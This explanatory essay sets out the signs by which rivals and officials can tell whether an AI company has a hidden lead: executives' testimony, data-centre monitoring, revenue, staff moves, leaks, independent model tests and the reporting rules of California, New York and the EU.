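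A research company that may later want to hide a lead should become reserved long before it has one, or keep talking about other subjects once it does. It can also wait for a legal reason to be quiet. Suppose lawyers silence a usually talkative company before a share sale, so that it is quiet in 70 percent of ordinary months and 90 percent of months when it has a secret. Its silence then raises the chance that it has a secret only from 10 to 12.5 percent. Silence can also conceal a failed training run, and a rival who assumes it must be a breakthrough may rush unnecessarily.

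### Under oath

In July 2025 Musk called Grok 4 "the smartest AI in the world", Fortune (2025) reported. But when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman in late April 2026, he said xAI would probably not be the first to reach AGI, according to The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won’t be the first to get to AGI*. OpenAI's lawyers asked him about his claim the previous summer that xAI would soon surpass every company except Google. He ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google and Chinese open-source models, and called xAI a much smaller company, according to The Slop, a little-known news site.

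He also admitted that xAI had to some extent "distilled" OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their output. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) describes this as perhaps the trial's biggest revelation so far. Few executives would volunteer in an interview that they had learned from a competitor's product.

Lying under oath can bring up to five years in prison. An opposing lawyer can also demand internal emails before the trial, read them out and insist on an answer, which a podcast host cannot do. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer drew several concessions from Musk over objections from Musk's lawyer.

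Witnesses still have motives, and Musk had a reason to make xAI look small, because OpenAI portrayed him as a competitor who had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he could control it. But SpaceX, which owned xAI, was about to sell shares, and a low ranking could only hurt the price, which makes the ranking more believable than the boast. The share sale also gave him a way to say less. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he avoided elaborating on xAI because SpaceX was in the quiet period before its listing.

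### Buildings and sales

A company cannot easily hide a large data centre. Epoch AI keeps a public database of the biggest ones, which it compiles from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its analysts estimate how much power a site can use by counting the cooling units on and around the buildings, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a one-gigawatt site can run about 500,000 to 670,000 chips.

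Outsiders have caught discrepancies this way. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis said only 15 gas turbines were running at xAI's data centre there. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, then took aerial thermal images that showed 33 giving off heat.

Large data centres usually take a year or more to build, so rivals get plenty of warning. But a satellite image doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or even whose model they are running. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity in data centres that SpaceX built. A company could also have many chips and waste them.

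Sales are a weaker and later sign of a lead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Todd expects that, if anything, the value of AI exceeds its price, because competition from open-source models keeps prices low.

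Anthropic's growth in March 2026 shows how a rival could misread such figures. Its sales rate jumped by 58 percent that month, according to Nolan, just before it announced Mythos Preview. Customers could not yet buy that model, so the jump came from older models and products. It was a good sign that Anthropic was doing well, but not evidence of what unreleased models the company had.

### Staff, spies and draft announcements

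Researchers who change jobs can also give away a lead. Even if they leave documents and trade secrets behind, they remember which approaches failed. California, where most of the American companies do their research, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such agreements in Britain to keep some staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Its willingness to pay them for that long suggests how long DeepMind thinks its methods stay valuable.

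Departures and hiring are hard to interpret from outside. A researcher may leave because the work is going badly, because its success has made them rich, or because Meta offered higher pay. A burst of hiring in one speciality is a better clue to what a company is working on than to how far it has got.

Spies could learn more. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies racing to build transformative AI. Theft of trained models or secret methods was among the most common events, and teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. The players were not risking prison or their companies, so real espionage is probably rarer. But if real companies steal as readily, secrecy may hide a lead from the public for much longer than from the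 best-informed rival.

Companies also leak information by accident. In late March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fortune found draft blog posts about it among files the company had left publicly accessible. A few days later, Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code. The first leak revealed to rivals that a much stronger model existed, and the second revealed how Anthropic had built the software around its models, but not how it had trained them.

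Anthropic wrote the drafts because it was preparing to launch the model. A company writes announcements, briefs partners and sets up web pages in the last weeks before a release, so leaks of this kind tend to come late. Anthropic never meant to sell Model 2, so that model would have needed no launch material. Outsiders learned of it only when the company published its risk report.

### Tests of released models

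Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and independent results usually follow within days or weeks. METR estimates a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon, for example, completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model with a horizon above 16 hours, a range in which METR has too few tasks to measure reliably and calls its results "unstable". METR thought its tests could still detect a much more capable model, but not measure precisely how much more capable it was.

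The leading companies' models have therefore outgrown one of the best outside tests. The way METR runs the test may also hide progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the programs that produced much of the improvement in 2025. If a company's advantage lay in such software, it could look no better than its rivals on METR's chart, even though programmers using the software noticed the difference.

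### What safety laws make companies report

None of these methods gives outsiders a right to know about an unreleased model. Three recent sets of rules partly provide that right, at least for officials.

| Rules | What they require for models used only inside a company | Who sees it | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and regular summaries of any assessments of those risks, by default every three months | The public sees the plan; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries in confidence | $1 million per violation |
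| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California's, after amendments | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice, with fines possible since August 2026 | Notice of a very large model within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold, and risk assessment during development | The European Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

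California's maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its July to September sales rate. The European maximum would be about $1 billion if applied to Anthropic's sales for the first nine months of 2026. The code of practice is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

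California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knowingly played down a model's ability to attack power stations could therefore break the law even if it had no shareholders and nobody traded on the lie. Securities law would not cover that case. But neither California nor New York forbids a company to understate how good its model is at mathematics or at inventing new training methods.

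A larger gap in both states' laws is that they cover only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company with a better method needs less computing for the same result, so the companies with the most valuable secrets may find it easiest to stay below the threshold. The EU's threshold for notice is 10^25, which covers more models, but the AI Act exempts models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. It isn't clear whether that exemption covers a model that writes most of a company's code every day.

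Rivals learn little directly from these reports, because officials must keep the sensitive parts confidential and companies may black out trade secrets in what they publish. The laws make an outright lie riskier, since an official may hold a dated document that contradicts it. California also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, so a company cannot count on their silence.

### How far ahead are the models inside?

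The simplest measure of the gap between a company's internal and public models is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months. Amodei said in his March 2025 interview that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, partly because it was not sure it wanted to "kick off a race", and that the delay had "real commercial consequences". Both delays came before the companies had large businesses to protect, and today's are probably shorter.

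Kaplan's record of Anthropic's models allows a newer estimate. Fable 5.2, the best model on sale in November 2026, scored 179.4 on AECI, the company's combined index of benchmarks. Anthropic's unreleased models had scored 175.8 in August and 181.8 in September, so its internal best passed Fable 5.2's score a little over halfway between the August and September models. The unreleased November model, which scored 186.3, came about 2.4 months after that point. By this method, Anthropic's customers were between two and three months behind its researchers.

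The size of the lead in months depends on the assumed pace of progress. The November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz treated 1.5 points as about a month's progress when he compared Model 2 with Mythos 5. At that rate, the gap is 4.6 months. Both point figures come from a handful of exploratory models and an index that may miss what an internal tool does best. Even the company may not know the true gap. Amodei said in the same interview that nobody really knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people".

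METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and in May 2026 it published one on the AI agents that companies use internally. That month METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating research, and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and said it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

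METR's time horizons can be used to roughly convert a lead in months into a difference in ability. METR's first study, in 2025, found that these horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster more recently. If they now double every four months, a model 2.4 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. And if research at Anthropic has almost doubled in speed, as METR's autumn calculation from private figures implied, Anthropic now makes nearly as much progress in 2.4 months as it used to make in five, so a lead that stays the same in months can hide a growing difference in ability.

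Evaluators with permanent access could shrink the part of the gap that outsiders can't see. Fudenberg and Koh argue that companies can benefit from committing to such access, because a company is less tempted to break an agreed pace if its rivals will find out quickly. In the earlier example, a company that secretly worked at full speed for six months gained three months on its rivals. If they had found out after one month, it would have gained only two weeks.

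### Which leads could stay hidden?

A company can be ahead in computing, in its methods or in its finished models, and each kind of lead leaves different traces.

| Trace | More computing | A better method | A stronger finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' remarks | Often, in advance | Rarely | Often, but exaggerated |
| Data centres and power | Often a year before use | Nothing | Nothing |
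| Sales and accounts | Contracts with suppliers, within months | Perhaps wider profit margins, after release | Growth, weeks or months after release |
| Staff who leave | Some plans | The main ideas, over months | Hints while they still work there |
| Accidental leaks | Possible at any time | Possible, seldom in full | Most likely in the weeks before launch |
| Independent tests | Nothing | Only the results, after release | Days or weeks after release |
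| Safety reports | Models above a threshold, to officials | Almost nothing | Some dangerous abilities, mostly to officials |

A company cannot hide a large lead in computing for long. It needs land, power and suppliers, and several of those leave public records before the first chip arrives. It can hide what it does with the chips, and a company that rents chips can hide how many it uses better than one that builds its own site.

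A company can keep a stronger finished model hidden for months if it doesn't sell the model and few outsiders use it. The company loses revenue by holding the model back, and the loss grows with its lead. Once the model is on sale, rivals can measure most of the lead within weeks.

A better method can stay hidden longest, because releasing the product doesn't reveal it. Rivals can try to infer it from how much computing a model used. If two companies' models are equally good and one used half as much computing, its method is about twice as efficient. But this works only if the estimate of computing is right, and satellites show only how much a company could have used. If a model took 10^26 operations and rivals believe it took three times as many, they will attribute its success to chips and underestimate the method's efficiency by a factor of three. They may then order more chips instead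 of looking for the better method.
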